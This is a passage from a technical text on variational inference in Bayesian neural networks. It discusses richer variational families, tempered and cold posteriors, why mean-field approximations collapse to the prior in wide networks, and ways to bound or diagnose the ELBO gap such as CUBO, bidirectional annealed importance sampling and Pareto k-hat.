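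Another approach fits q by matching the gradient of log q to the gradient of the log posterior, instead of maximising the ELBO. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to large image classifiers and reports lower errors and better uncertainty estimates than dropout, Laplace's method and a noisy-gradient sampler. Because such networks are very hard to train from scratch, the paper centres the prior on pretrained weights.

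### Richer families

The approximations so far have treated the weights as independent. A richer family can shrink the ELBO gap, but it needs more parameters, and in some cases its ELBO is impossible to compute. The ELBO contains the average of log q(w), so computing it requires a density for q, not just a way to draw samples from it. The table gives the number of parameters in q for one layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, which has 160,000 weights.

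| family | parameters | dependencies it can represent | density of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean-field Gaussian | 320,000 | none | simple formula |
| low-rank plus diagonal, rank 5 | 1.1 million | correlations along 5 directions | formula with a 5 × 5 matrix |
| matrix-variate Gaussian | 320,400 | correlations between rows and between columns | formula |
| full-covariance Gaussian | 12.8 billion | every pairwise correlation | formula, far too large to use |
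| mixture of 5 mean-field Gaussians | 1.6 million | several separate peaks | sum of 5 terms |
| normalising flow, 10 planar layers | 3.5 million | curved shapes, one direction per layer | formula |
| semi-implicit, 100 units before the output | over 16 million | curved shapes and several peaks | no formula |
| implicit | depends on the generator | in principle almost any | no formula |

The matrix-variate family, which Louizos and Welling applied to neural networks in 2016, uses one covariance matrix for the rows of the weight matrix and one for the columns. The covariance of two weights is the product of the matching entries, so the family needs far fewer parameters than a full covariance matrix over all the weights. The true posterior need not have this product structure.

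The density of a normalising flow can be computed because its layers are invertible functions, each of which stretches or squeezes volume by a calculable factor. The planar layers in the table are the simplest kind. Each changes the distribution along only one direction, so ten of them change it along at most ten directions in a 160,000-dimensional space.

The MNIST results of Tomczak and colleagues suggest that the choice of variational family is only part of the problem. Two low-rank methods had error rates of 1.54% and 1.72%, compared with 2.42% for plain mean-field. But mean-field did best of all, at 1.34%, when they also inferred the means of the prior. This weakens the prior's pull on the means of the weights, and they recommend multiplying the μ² part of the KL formula by about 0.05. At that setting, the bound carries an extra penalty of about 1.5 nats per weight. It is still a valid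 lower bound on the log evidence of the extended model, in which the prior means are uncertain. With the usual fixed prior, mean-field networks tend to revert to the prior as they get wider, as the next section discusses.

Semi-implicit families go furthest. Take the two-weight network again, with its two mirror-image peaks. Toss a coin to get ε = 1 or −1, then draw both weights independently from narrow Gaussians centred on (ε, ε). Given ε the weights are independent, yet overall they always share a sign, and q covers both peaks. If the Gaussians barely overlap, this raises the ELBO by log 2, or 0.69 nats, over a q that covers one peak. With two values of ε the density of q is a sum of two terms. If ε is continuous and a neural network turns it into the means and variances, the sum becomes an integral:

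q(w) = ∫ q(w | ε) q(ε) dε

This leads back to the kind of integral that made the evidence intractable. An implicit family skips the Gaussian step and uses a network to turn noise directly into weights, so there is no density to write down.

The optimiser needs only the gradient of log q with respect to the weights, called the score, and not the density itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Implicit Variational Inference*, compare ways of estimating the score. The original semi-implicit method averages over a few random values of ε and optimises a looser bound, which tightens as more values are used. Its successor runs a small HMC chain at each step to find values of ε that could have produced a given w, which is slow and can be unstable.

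Wang and colleagues train a second network to predict the score of q. The score of q at w is the average of the scores of q(w | ε) over all the ε that could have led to w, and those individual scores have simple formulas. A network trained by least squares to predict them from w alone learns their average, which is the score of q. Training alternates between improving this network and improving q. Under assumptions of smoothness and boundedness, Wang and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the ELBO shrinks to a floor proportional to the error of the learned score, so a poor score network can stop q short of even a local optimum.

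The method finds a direction that increases the ELBO, but it never computes log q(w), so training does not produce a value of the ELBO and the fit has to be judged from samples. Mean-field inference has an ELBO that is easy to estimate, but its variational family is often too small to approximate the posterior well.

### Down-weighting the KL term

Practitioners often find that a variational network fits its training data poorly, and a common fix is to multiply the KL term by a number β below 1:

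E_q[log p(D | w)] − β KL(q||prior)

This looks like a mild adjustment, but it changes what q approximates. Dividing the expression by β doesn't move its maximum, and the result is the ELBO of a model whose likelihood is p(D | w) raised to the power 1/β. The best q is now an approximation to

p(w) p(D | w)^(1/β), divided by its integral

With β = ½, every observation counts twice. In the averaging model of the previous section, ten observations would count as twenty, and the exact variance of the output would drop from 1/11 to 1/21.

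The new objective does not bound the log evidence of the original model either. For the two-weight network, with an unrestricted q:

| β | best value of the objective | ordinary ELBO of that q | ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.38 | −2.38 | 0 |
| ½ | −1.65 | −2.54 | 0.16 |

At β = ½, the objective's best value is 0.73 nats above the log evidence, so treating it as an ELBO would give a negative gap, which a true ELBO cannot have. With an unrestricted q and any β below 1, the best value is never lower than the log evidence. Recomputing the ordinary ELBO for the fitted q gives a valid bound. In this example, the recomputed gap shows that even a perfect fit to the altered target is 0.16 nats away from the true posterior.

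In IVON, λ plays this role by raising the likelihood to the power λ/N. Shen and colleagues mostly keep λ close to N, so their large runs optimise roughly the ordinary ELBO, but they use a larger λ when fine-tuning on small data sets because it stabilises training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues use a λ of a billion or more with about 17,000 training problems. Their most successful variant collapsed completely when they lowered λ to a hundred million.

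### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior raises the product of prior and likelihood to a power 1/T, with the temperature T below 1, which sharpens the distribution around its peaks. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this from tempering, which changes only the likelihood. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so with such a prior, a cold posterior is the same as a tempered posterior with a smaller prior variance.

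Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that cold posteriors (T < 1) predict better than the true Bayes posterior (T = 1). They sampled from the posterior with careful Markov chain Monte Carlo, so a crude variational family could not explain the result. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained normally. Cooling improved them a lot, for instance when ResNet-20, a small image classifier, was tested on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs.

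This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who uses the ELBO gap to judge an approximation. If the exact posterior predicts badly, a smaller gap means a closer approximation to a posterior that nobody should want. Wenzel and colleagues drew that conclusion themselves and asked what use better approximations would be.

One reply is that the model was wrong and cooling partly corrects it. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors imply far more label noise than benchmark data sets contain. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions. In Gaussian process regression with Gaussian noise, using a temperature T is the same as exact inference with the noise variance and the prior variance both multiplied by T. Classification has no such equivalence. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, cooling to T =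 ½ squares them to 0.81 and 0.01, which no longer add up to one, so the cooled likelihood is not a probability distribution over labels.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the test with long runs of HMC, but their networks reached nearly their best performance at T = 1, and cooling sometimes made them worse. They attribute most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each image. The copies carry extra information, but the usual likelihood still counts each image once, so it is not obvious what the correct posterior for such a network would be. The objection of Wenzel and colleagues is therefore much weaker for networks trained without augmentation. Most image classifiers in practical use do rely on augmentation, though, and for those the ELBO gap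 measures the distance to a posterior whose definition is in doubt.

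## Why is the gap large for wide networks?

Adding hidden units gives a network more ways to represent the same function. The posterior spreads over all of them, and a mean-field q cannot match that spread. In very wide networks, the best mean-field q can end up not reflecting the data at all.

### Permutations and sign flips

In a network with one hidden layer of M units, swapping units leaves the function unchanged, so each peak of the posterior generally has M! copies, one for each ordering. If the activation function φ is odd (φ(−a) = −φ(a)), as tanh is, the sign flips seen in the two-weight network multiply the number of copies by 2^M.

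If q matches one copy perfectly and the copies do not overlap, the posterior density wherever q has mass is q's density divided by the number of copies, so the gap is the log of that number. For M = 50, permutations contribute log 50!, or 148 nats, and sign flips contribute another 35 nats. For the MNIST networks of the previous section, with two hidden layers of 400 units, permutations alone contribute about 4,000 nats.

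As in the two-weight network, this part of the gap does not harm predictions, because every copy describes the same functions. But it distorts comparisons between networks, because going from 50 to 100 units adds 215 nats to the gap even if the fit is just as good. Adding log M! to the ELBO still gives a valid lower bound when the copies are separate, but when they overlap, that correction is too large and the result may exceed the log evidence.

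Overlap is likely in practice because variational training tends to switch units off. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) discusses this as overpruning. A unit's output weight concentrates around zero, so its input weights can return to the prior, which lowers the KL term. Swapping two switched-off units leaves q unchanged, so those swaps add nothing to the gap. With 30 of 50 units switched off, the permutations add 74 nats instead of 148.

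### The invariance gap

Kurle and colleagues give a formula that covers permutations and some other invariances too. Let q₀ be a mean-field approximation, and let q_mix be the average of its copies under every transformation that leaves the likelihood unchanged. For permutations,

q_mix(w) = (1/M!) Σ q₀(Pw)

where the sum runs over all reorderings P of the units. Every copy has the same expected log-likelihood, so q₀ and q_mix differ only in their KL term. If the prior treats all units alike, log [q_mix(w)/p(w)] has the same value at w and at every reordering of w. Its average under q_mix therefore equals its average under q₀, and

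ELBO(q_mix) − ELBO(q₀) = KL(q₀||prior) − KL(q_mix||prior) = E_q₀[log q₀ − log q_mix] = KL(q₀||q_mix)

Kurle and colleagues call this the invariance gap. It is never negative, so q_mix never has the lower ELBO. Their main text reverses the first difference, but the lemmas in their appendix imply the order given here.

Rearranging the formula shows what ordinary mean-field training maximises:

ELBO(q₀) = ELBO(q_mix) − KL(q₀||q_mix)

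The last term penalizes any q₀ that differs from its copies. The penalty is zero when q₀ is the prior, because reordering the units does not change the prior. Training on the looser bound therefore pulls q₀ towards the prior. For permutations, the penalty cannot exceed log M!. Once the copies no longer overlap, it is constant and stops affecting the optimization of q₀.

Continuous invariances have no such ceiling. In the earlier model whose output f is the average of K weights, some weights can rise while others fall without changing f. There q_mix can equal the true posterior exactly. The q₀ that corresponds to it gives each weight a variance of K/11, and although its weights are independent, it gets both the mean and the variance of f exactly right. But its gap is

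½ (K − 1) [log 11 + 1/11 − 1] ≈ 0.74 (K − 1)

With ten weights, the gap is 6.7 nats for the q that gives the exact posterior of f, and 2.3 nats for the q that maximises the ELBO but gets the variance of f wrong. If all ten observations equal 1, then with 13 or more weights the q that gives the exact posterior of f has a lower ELBO than the prior, which ignores the data.

Neural networks have the same kind of invariance in each layer. If a unit in the first hidden layer has 400 incoming weights and there are 100 training inputs, the weights can move in at least 300 directions without changing the unit's value on any of those inputs. Kurle and colleagues can correct the ELBO exactly in the linear model but have not found an efficient way to do it for networks with several layers.

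Other researchers have tried to remove the symmetries from the network itself. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) lists several proposals:

- sorting the hidden units by their biases, so that only one ordering remains
- giving individual weights their own offsets
- adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it
- regularising against the scaling symmetry of ReLU units, whose incoming weights can double while the outgoing ones halve
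- averaging the model over its symmetric copies

Sorting the units removes only the permutations, which contribute at most log M! nats to the gap per hidden layer and do not harm predictions. It does not remove the directions in weight space that leave the outputs on the training inputs unchanged, so sorting alone is unlikely to stop q from moving towards the prior.

### Collapse to the prior

Coker and colleagues prove how far the drift goes. With one input and one hidden layer, their network is

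f(x) = (1/√M) Σ a_k φ(b_k x + c_k)

where every weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor 1/√M keeps the prior variance of the output from growing with the width. As M increases, the exact posterior over functions approaches that of a Gaussian process, which does learn from the data. The theorem concerns the best mean-field q. For any fixed data set, with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function of limited slope, its predictive distribution converges to the prior predictive distribution. This holds at any depth.

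The proof has three steps. First, the prior is itself a mean-field distribution, so the best q must have at least as high an ELBO as the prior. Its KL term therefore cannot be larger than the improvement in expected log-likelihood, and that improvement cannot be larger than a perfect fit would give. Kurle and colleagues write the limit as

KL(q||prior) ≤ Σ [s²(xₙ) + yₙ²] / (2σ²)

where s²(xₙ) is the prior variance of the output at the nth input and σ² is the noise variance. Take the two observations used earlier, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = −1 at x = −1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. With tanh units s² is below 1, so the KL term is at most 8 nats, whether the network has ten units or ten million.

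The same reasoning limits the ELBO gap, because the log evidence cannot exceed the log-likelihood of a perfect fit. On these two observations, the best q has a gap of at most 8 nats at any width. Permutations cannot add 148 nats to the gap of a 50-unit network here, because a q with that gap would have a lower ELBO than the prior. They can add the full amount only when the data are more informative than these two observations.

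The second step shows that 8 nats do not go far in a wide network. Half the sum of the squared means of the weights is part of the KL term. With an odd activation function, a unit whose incoming weights have mean zero has an average output of zero, whatever their variance. To move the network's mean output, q has to shift the means on both sides of a unit, and the unit's contribution is at most the product of the two shifts, divided by √M. Adding up the units gives

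|mean of f(x)| ≤ √(1 + x²) KL(q||prior) / √M

With a KL term of 8 nats, the mean output at x = 1 can be at most 11.3/√M for a network with M units. This limit is 1.6 for 50 units, which is above the observed value of 1, but only 0.11 for 10,000 units. Raising the mean there from 0 to 1 requires a KL term of at least 5 nats with 50 units and at least 71 nats with 10,000.

Third, Coker and colleagues show that the output variance reverts to its prior value at the same 1/√M rate. Because both the mean and the variance revert, the improvement in expected log-likelihood disappears, and the first step implies that the KL term also goes to zero.

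In the linear model with K weights, the mean of f did not revert to the prior. Only one layer has to shift, so moving the mean by m adds m²/2 nats to the KL term for any K. In a network with a hidden layer of M units, the added KL grows with √M because each unit's contribution is the product of its activation and its output weight.

*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), which gives an earlier version of the result, compares the variational network with a model that draws the incoming weights once at random and keeps them fixed. Extra units add no KL penalty in that model, so it does not collapse. In a variational network, each extra unit's incoming weights add to the KL term as soon as their distribution differs from the prior.

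Coker and colleagues say that their bounds are generally too loose to be useful at the widths people usually train. If the data set grows along with the network, the bounds guarantee that the mean and variance revert to their prior values only when the width grows faster than N^(L+1), where N is the number of observations and L the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, N² is 3.6 billion. But in their experiments on two observations, networks with more than 1,000 units already had a mean within about 0.01 of the prior mean. On two small real data sets with tanh units, test error rose with width. The collapse to the prior thus happens at much smaller widths than the bounds guarantee, at least when data are scarce. For logistic and Student's t likelihoods, they prove only that the mean and variance revert, and leave the rest as a conjecture.

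The theorem does not extend to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The average output of a ReLU unit under the prior is positive and depends on x. Giving every output weight a mean of 1/√M adds half a nat in total to the KL divergence between q and the prior, at any width, and raises the mean of f(x) to √(1 + x²)/√(2π), which is 0.56 at x = 1 and 1.26 at x = 3. Coker and colleagues construct a data set that follows this curve, for which the best mean-field q does not revert to the prior mean at any width.

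But ReLU helps only in some cases. The curve that a wide ReLU network can fit with little KL divergence from the prior has the same height at x and −x, so it does not help fit observations of 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. On the other data sets that Coker and colleagues tried, wider ReLU networks also fitted the data worse, though they did not always move closer to the prior.

### Does a better mean-field q exist?

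Researchers disagreed for some time about whether the mean-field family was too small or maximizing the ELBO selected the wrong member of it. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) treat these as separate questions and judge an approximation by its predictions rather than its weights.

For a single hidden layer of ReLU units, they prove that the family is too small. Suppose the training inputs form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. One would expect the network to be confident at the clusters and uncertain between them. Let p and q be two inputs on a line through the origin, one on each side, and let r be a point on that line nearer to the origin than both. Any mean-field Gaussian then satisfies

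Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it cannot exceed 0.02 at such a point between them, whatever the prior or the optimiser. This limit arises because the output weights are independent. For fixed incoming weights, the output variance is a constant plus a sum of terms Var(a_k) ReLU(b_k x + c_k)². Each term is convex in x, so their sum cannot bulge in the middle. Correlated output weights would add negative terms and make a bulge possible. Long HMC runs and the infinitely wide network both showed much higher uncertainty between the clusters, so the model does not have this limit.

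With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears. Foong and colleagues make the early weights almost deterministic, so that one unit in the last hidden layer computes the desired mean, up to a constant, and another computes the square root of the desired variance. If the second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, the network's output has the desired variance at every input. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) extends this to the whole predictive distribution, which is the expressiveness result mentioned earlier.

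Farquhar and colleagues also used HMC to sample from networks with about 1,000 weights. They fitted two Gaussians to a single peak of the posterior, one with a full covariance matrix and one with independent weights. The independent Gaussian had a large disadvantage in shallow networks, but this fell quickly with depth. They conclude that some posterior peaks in deep networks are nearly mean-field.

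This is consistent with the collapse theorem, because the construction shows that a good q exists, whereas the theorem describes the q with the highest ELBO. Making weights almost deterministic increases the KL penalty in the ELBO. Under a prior with standard deviation 1, narrowing a weight to a standard deviation of 0.001 adds 6.4 nats to the penalty, so doing this to the 2,500 weights between two layers of 50 units adds about 16,000 nats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their q might have a very low ELBO and that they have not proved that variational inference would find it.

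Foong and colleagues started training from a q that was already uncertain between the clusters, and maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so poor optimisation cannot be the whole explanation. They also trained networks with one to ten hidden layers in the ordinary way. These networks were often overconfident between the clusters by a factor of ten, and deeper networks did no better.

The loss matters when a system uses its uncertainty to decide what to learn next. Foong and colleagues started from five labelled examples of a ship-propulsion data set and 50 times added the example with the highest predictive variance. They then measured the error on held-out data, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1:

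| method | hidden layers | error, examples chosen by variance | error, examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact inference, infinite width | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| mean-field | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| exact inference, infinite width | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| mean-field | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network missed whole clusters of examples near the centre of the data and did far worse than random choice. Deeper mean-field networks did about as well as random choice, without the improvement that exact inference gave.

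Farquhar and colleagues point instead to ImageNet, where mean-field networks classify about as well as networks with structured covariances. But ImageNet is far too large a dataset for the collapse theorem to constrain the networks trained on it.

### What happens as the data grow

The collapse theorem applies to a fixed dataset and a widening network, while Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory applies to a fixed network and a growing dataset. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, the posterior becomes Gaussian as the number of observations n grows, and the log evidence falls short of the log-likelihood of the true parameters by about (d/2) log n. Neural networks are singular, which means that different weights can give the same function and the posterior need not become Gaussian. A number λ, which is at most d/2 and often far smaller, then takes the place of the coefficient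 d/2. It describes how quickly the prior probability of nearly perfect weight settings shrinks as the required fit becomes stricter.

Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, apply this to the ELBO. For several models and variational families, earlier work had shown that the best ELBO follows the same pattern with a different coefficient, λ_vfe, which is never smaller than λ. Subtracting one from the other gives

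gap ≈ (λ_vfe − λ) log n

If the two coefficients differ, the gap grows without limit as data accumulate.

One of Wei and Lau's test cases shows how the difference depends on width. The network is a sum of H tanh units without biases, Σ a_k tanh(b_k x), and the data come from a function that is zero everywhere. The λ values they list for four widths are close to √H/2. In the mean-field approximation, the units are independent and cannot cancel one another, so each unit's output must separately be about 1/√n under q. This adds ½ log n per unit to the variational free energy, which makes λ_vfe equal to H/2. The exact posterior also includes settings in which the units cancel, so λ is smaller.

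| hidden units H | weights | λ | λ_vfe, mean-field | growth of the gap per tenfold increase in data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 1.93 | 7.5 | 13 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.53 | 25 | 49 |
| 115 | 230 | 5.36 | 57.5 | 120 |
| 280 | 560 | 8.36 | 140 | 303 |

The gap per observation still shrinks, because log n grows much more slowly than n. For 280 units, the formula gives about 0.12 nats per observation at n = 10,000 and 0.002 at n = 1,000,000. These are approximations for large n that assume the network can represent the function that generated the data.

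A different variational family could in principle stop the gap from growing. Watanabe's theory guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the network's misfit into a simple product of powers. Wei and Lau build q from independent distributions in those coordinates and map it back to the weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, a simplified version of the gap stays bounded as n grows. The simplified version replaces the sample misfit with its expected value.

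Nobody can compute the change of coordinates for realistic networks, so Wei and Lau train a normalising flow to approximate it. They start the flow from a generalised gamma distribution instead of the usual Gaussian. With small flows, this gave a clearly better ELBO on ReLU networks and on linear networks with a narrow hidden layer. With larger flows the advantage shrank, and on tanh networks starting from the Gaussian sometimes did better.

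## Can the gap be measured?

The ELBO gap is the log evidence minus the ELBO, and training a variational network gives only the ELBO. In the two-weight network, the q with means (1, 1) and standard deviations (0.5, 0.5) has an ELBO of −3.26 and a gap of 0.88 nats, but the ELBO alone would not distinguish this gap from one of zero or 2.8. The gap cannot exceed 2.81 because the log evidence cannot exceed the log-likelihood of a perfect fit, which is −0.45 for these two observations. In larger models the range is far wider. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 1 to nearly 500 nats for the KL divergence from a variational approximation to the exact posterior.

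### Comparing two ELBOs

Subtracting one ELBO from another cancels the log evidence, as long as the model, prior and data set stay the same:

ELBO(q₁) − ELBO(q₂) = gap(q₂) − gap(q₁)

In the two-weight network, the q above has an ELBO 2.77 nats higher than the prior's, so its gap is 2.77 nats smaller. The same subtraction works for comparing a mean-field family with a low-rank one, or two training runs of the same network, as long as each ELBO is averaged over enough draws from q.

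If the prior or the architecture changes, the evidence changes too, and the subtraction leaves a second difference behind:

ELBO_A − ELBO_B = [log p_A(D) − log p_B(D)] − [gap_A − gap_B]

The ELBO is the log evidence minus the gap, so measuring the ELBO alone does not determine either one. Earlier, the averaging model with 100 weights had an ELBO 3.57 nats below that of the model with one weight, and all of the difference was gap. By contrast, q is exact in the one-weight model, so its gap stays at zero and any change in its ELBO comes from the evidence. If its ten observations average 1, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 lowers the ELBO by 1.8 nats.

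Rescaling the KL term also makes the comparison invalid. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product of two factors, puts the prior on those factors, and multiplies the KL terms in its training objective by a coefficient β. This objective is not comparable with the ELBO of an ordinary network because the priors differ and, unless β = 1, the objective is not an ELBO.

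Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, call the ELBO "next to useless" for assessing how well variational inference has fitted. They argue that the ELBO has no natural scale, so no particular value means that q is good enough. That is correct for any single ELBO. They also argue that the joint density p(D | w) p(w) includes an unknown constant that changes under reparametrization, so comparing the ELBOs of two approximations is meaningless.

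A smooth, invertible change of variables does not change the ELBO. Huggins and colleagues prove that it leaves the KL divergence unchanged, and the evidence stays the same because it is the probability of the data. The ELBO can shift only if the code drops constants from the prior or the likelihood, or omits the Jacobian factor that accounts for the change in volume. Two fits that use the same code for the joint density have the same offset, which cancels when their ELBOs are compared. The ELBO can therefore rank approximations to the same posterior, but it cannot show that any of them is accurate.

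Even ranking approximations by their ELBO needs care when the ranking is used to decide when to stop optimizing. Yao and colleagues fitted a linear regression with 100 coefficients to 10,000 observations and stopped when the relative change in the ELBO fell below a threshold. At the software's recommended threshold of 0.01, the ELBO seemed to have converged, but a stricter threshold of 0.00001 gave a much better approximation.

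### Raising the lower bound

To learn the size of the gap, one has to locate the log evidence itself. A tighter lower bound is the easier half of the job. For a weight setting w drawn from q, define the importance ratio

r(w) = p(D | w) p(w) / q(w)

This is the ratio from the Jensen's inequality argument: its average under q is the evidence, and the average of its log is the ELBO. Between the two lies a family of bounds. Draw S settings, average their ratios first and take the log afterwards:

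L_S = E_q[log (r₁ + … + r_S)/S]

With S = 1 this is the ELBO. As S grows, the average inside the log varies less, and L_S rises towards the log evidence. L_S is still a lower bound at every S, by the same inequality.

A single run is also unlikely to overestimate the log evidence by much. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, point out that if an estimate of the evidence is non-negative and correct on average, the chance that its logarithm exceeds the log evidence by b nats is below e^(−b). For 5 nats, that is less than 0.7%.

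This works well in the averaging model with K = 100 weights. The variance of r/p(D) under the best mean-field q is 2.8, so 1,000 draws are enough to estimate the log evidence, and therefore the gap of 3.57, to within about 0.05 nats.

However, errors in separate weights multiply. Suppose the true posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, and q makes every standard deviation 10% too small. With 1,000 weights, the ELBO gap is only 10.4 nats, but reducing the standard error of the average ratio to the size of the evidence takes about 2 × 10^12 draws, and this number grows exponentially with the number of weights. With fewer draws, L_S is still a valid lower bound, but it may be far below the log evidence.

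### An upper bound from the same ratios

A lower bound on the log evidence can only show that the gap is larger than some value. Showing that the gap is smaller than some value requires an upper bound, which is harder to find. Grosse and colleagues explain that a good lower bound only requires finding regions where the posterior has a lot of mass, while an upper bound requires showing that no other such regions exist.

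Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, build one by squaring the ratio. Since r(w) = p(D) p(w | D)/q(w),

E_q[r²] = p(D)² (1 + χ²)

where χ² is the χ²-divergence from the posterior to q, the average under q of (p(w | D)/q(w))² minus 1. Taking half the log gives the χ upper bound, or CUBO:

CUBO = ½ log E_q[r²] = log p(D) + ½ log(1 + χ²)

The divergence is never negative, so the CUBO is never below the log evidence. Replacing the square with a general power n, and the half with 1/n, connects the CUBO to the ELBO. The expression tends to the ELBO as n goes to 0, equals the log evidence at n = 1, and is an upper bound that loosens as n increases above 1.

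An upper and a lower bound together bracket the gap:

0 ≤ gap ≤ CUBO − ELBO

The two bounds need not come from the same q, and in practice one fits a separate q for each. The averaging model shows why, because both bounds have exact formulas there (values in nats):

| K | best ELBO, below the log evidence by | CUBO of the same q, above by | lowest mean-field CUBO, above by | width of the best bracket |
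|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | infinite | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.27 | infinite | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 4.0 |

The q that maximises the ELBO is too narrow in some directions, so the squared ratio has an infinite average when K is small. Minimising the CUBO gives a wider q. At K = 10, this q gives each weight a variance of 9.5, compared with a true variance of 9.1 and 5.0 for the q that maximises the ELBO. Someone who did not know the log evidence could conclude from the two bounds that the gap is at most 2.7 nats, and the true gap is 2.27.

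Huggins and colleagues computed such a bracket for a standard example with ten unknowns, a model that estimates the effect of a treatment at eight schools. In the usual form of the model, the spread of the school effects depends on another unknown, and a mean-field q cannot represent that dependence. In this form, the CUBO was 7 nats above the ELBO. After they rewrote the model to make the unknowns less dependent on each other, the difference fell to 0.8 nats. They also use such brackets to bound the Wasserstein distance.

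The CUBO is hard to estimate reliably from draws because the log of a finite average of squares is too low on average. An estimated CUBO can therefore fall below the log evidence. In the first and second rows of the table, the CUBO of the ELBO's q is infinite, but any finite sample would give a finite estimate. Dieng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by minimising the exponential of the CUBO, for which sampling gives unbiased gradients. This helps with fitting but does not make the final estimate a guaranteed bound.

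The problem is worse when q misses a peak. Suppose q exactly reproduces one of the two mirror-image halves of the two-weight posterior and puts nothing on the other. Every draw from q then has the same ratio, which is half the evidence. The estimated ELBO and CUBO therefore both equal −3.07, so the two bounds appear to meet at the log evidence, which is actually −2.38.

### Annealing in both directions

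Importance sampling struggles because it jumps from q to the posterior in one step. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) takes many small steps instead. It starts at the prior and raises the likelihood to a power β that climbs from 0 to 1:

1. Draw w from the prior and set a running weight to 1.
2. Raise β a little, by Δ, and multiply the running weight by p(D | w)^Δ.
3. Move w with a few steps of a sampler, such as HMC, that leaves the distribution proportional to p(w) p(D | w)^β unchanged.
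4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β = 1.

The final weight equals the evidence on average, even if the sampler in step 3 mixes poorly, so its log is a lower bound in the same sense as L_S. Adding intermediate steps brings this bound closer to the log evidence, and no variational family limits how close it can get.

Running the chain backwards gives the upper bound. The chain starts from an exact posterior draw, and β is lowered from 1 to 0, with the weight divided by p(D | w)^Δ at each step. The final weight equals 1/p(D) on average, so minus its log is an upper bound on log p(D), with the same small chance of error in the opposite direction. Grosse and colleagues call the combination of the two bounds bidirectional Monte Carlo.

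The two-weight network is small enough that a grid can supply the exact draws. With a single step, the forward chain's average log weight is −6.03, which is the expected log-likelihood under the prior. The backward chain gives −1.19, the expected log-likelihood under the posterior. These values bracket the log evidence of −2.38 and are 4.84 nats apart. With T equal steps and a sampler that mixes perfectly at each one, the bracket narrows to 4.84/T, or about 0.05 nats for 100 steps.

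No grid exists for larger models, but simulated data come with an exact posterior draw. Suppose we draw w from the prior and then generate data D from the likelihood at that w. The pair has the same joint distribution as if we had drawn D first and then w from the posterior given D, so w is an exact draw from that posterior. Real data come without such a w, so the backward chain has no exact posterior draw to start from.

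Grosse and colleagues tested the method on three models, each with a simulated data set of 50 points in 25 dimensions. The forward and backward estimates agreed to within 1 nat in every case, so they could treat the log evidence as known and measure the errors of other methods. For a model that sorts points into ten clusters, the best variational bound after many random restarts was still 15 nats too low, even after adding log 10! (about 15 nats) to account for the interchangeable cluster labels. Starting the optimiser from the parameters that had generated the data did not improve the solution, so the remaining gap came from the variational family and not from a failed search.

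An error of that size matters for choosing between models. When Grosse and colleagues fitted all three models to data from each, the correct model scored 6 to 69 nats higher than the other two. On the clustering model, AIS came within about 7 nats of the truth in 38 seconds, while one variational run took a tenth of a second.

As a trial run for a BNN, one could use the method to draw weights from the prior, generate labels for the real training inputs, fit q to those labels, and measure its gap exactly. Grosse and colleagues say that results on simulated data give only a rough indication of accuracy on real data. They also had to fix quantities such as the noise level, because weak priors over them tended to produce data sets whose structure was either not visible or trivially obvious. The usual priors for networks have a similar problem, since labels simulated from them may look nothing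 like the real ones.

### The Pareto k̂ diagnostic

Yao and colleagues avoid the evidence altogether. They look at how the importance ratios are distributed, and in particular at the largest ones. If q is much narrower than the posterior somewhere, a few draws from q will land where the posterior density is many times higher than q's, and their ratios will dwarf the rest. The procedure, in the current version by Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, is:

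1. Draw S weight settings from q and compute r for each.
2. Keep the M largest ratios, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. For 4,000 draws, M is 189.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. This is a standard model for the tail of a distribution, with a shape parameter k. For positive k, the chance of exceeding a large value r falls off roughly as r^(−1/k).
4. Report the fitted shape, k̂.

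Multiplying every ratio by the same constant rescales the tail and leaves its shape alone, so the unknown evidence drops out.

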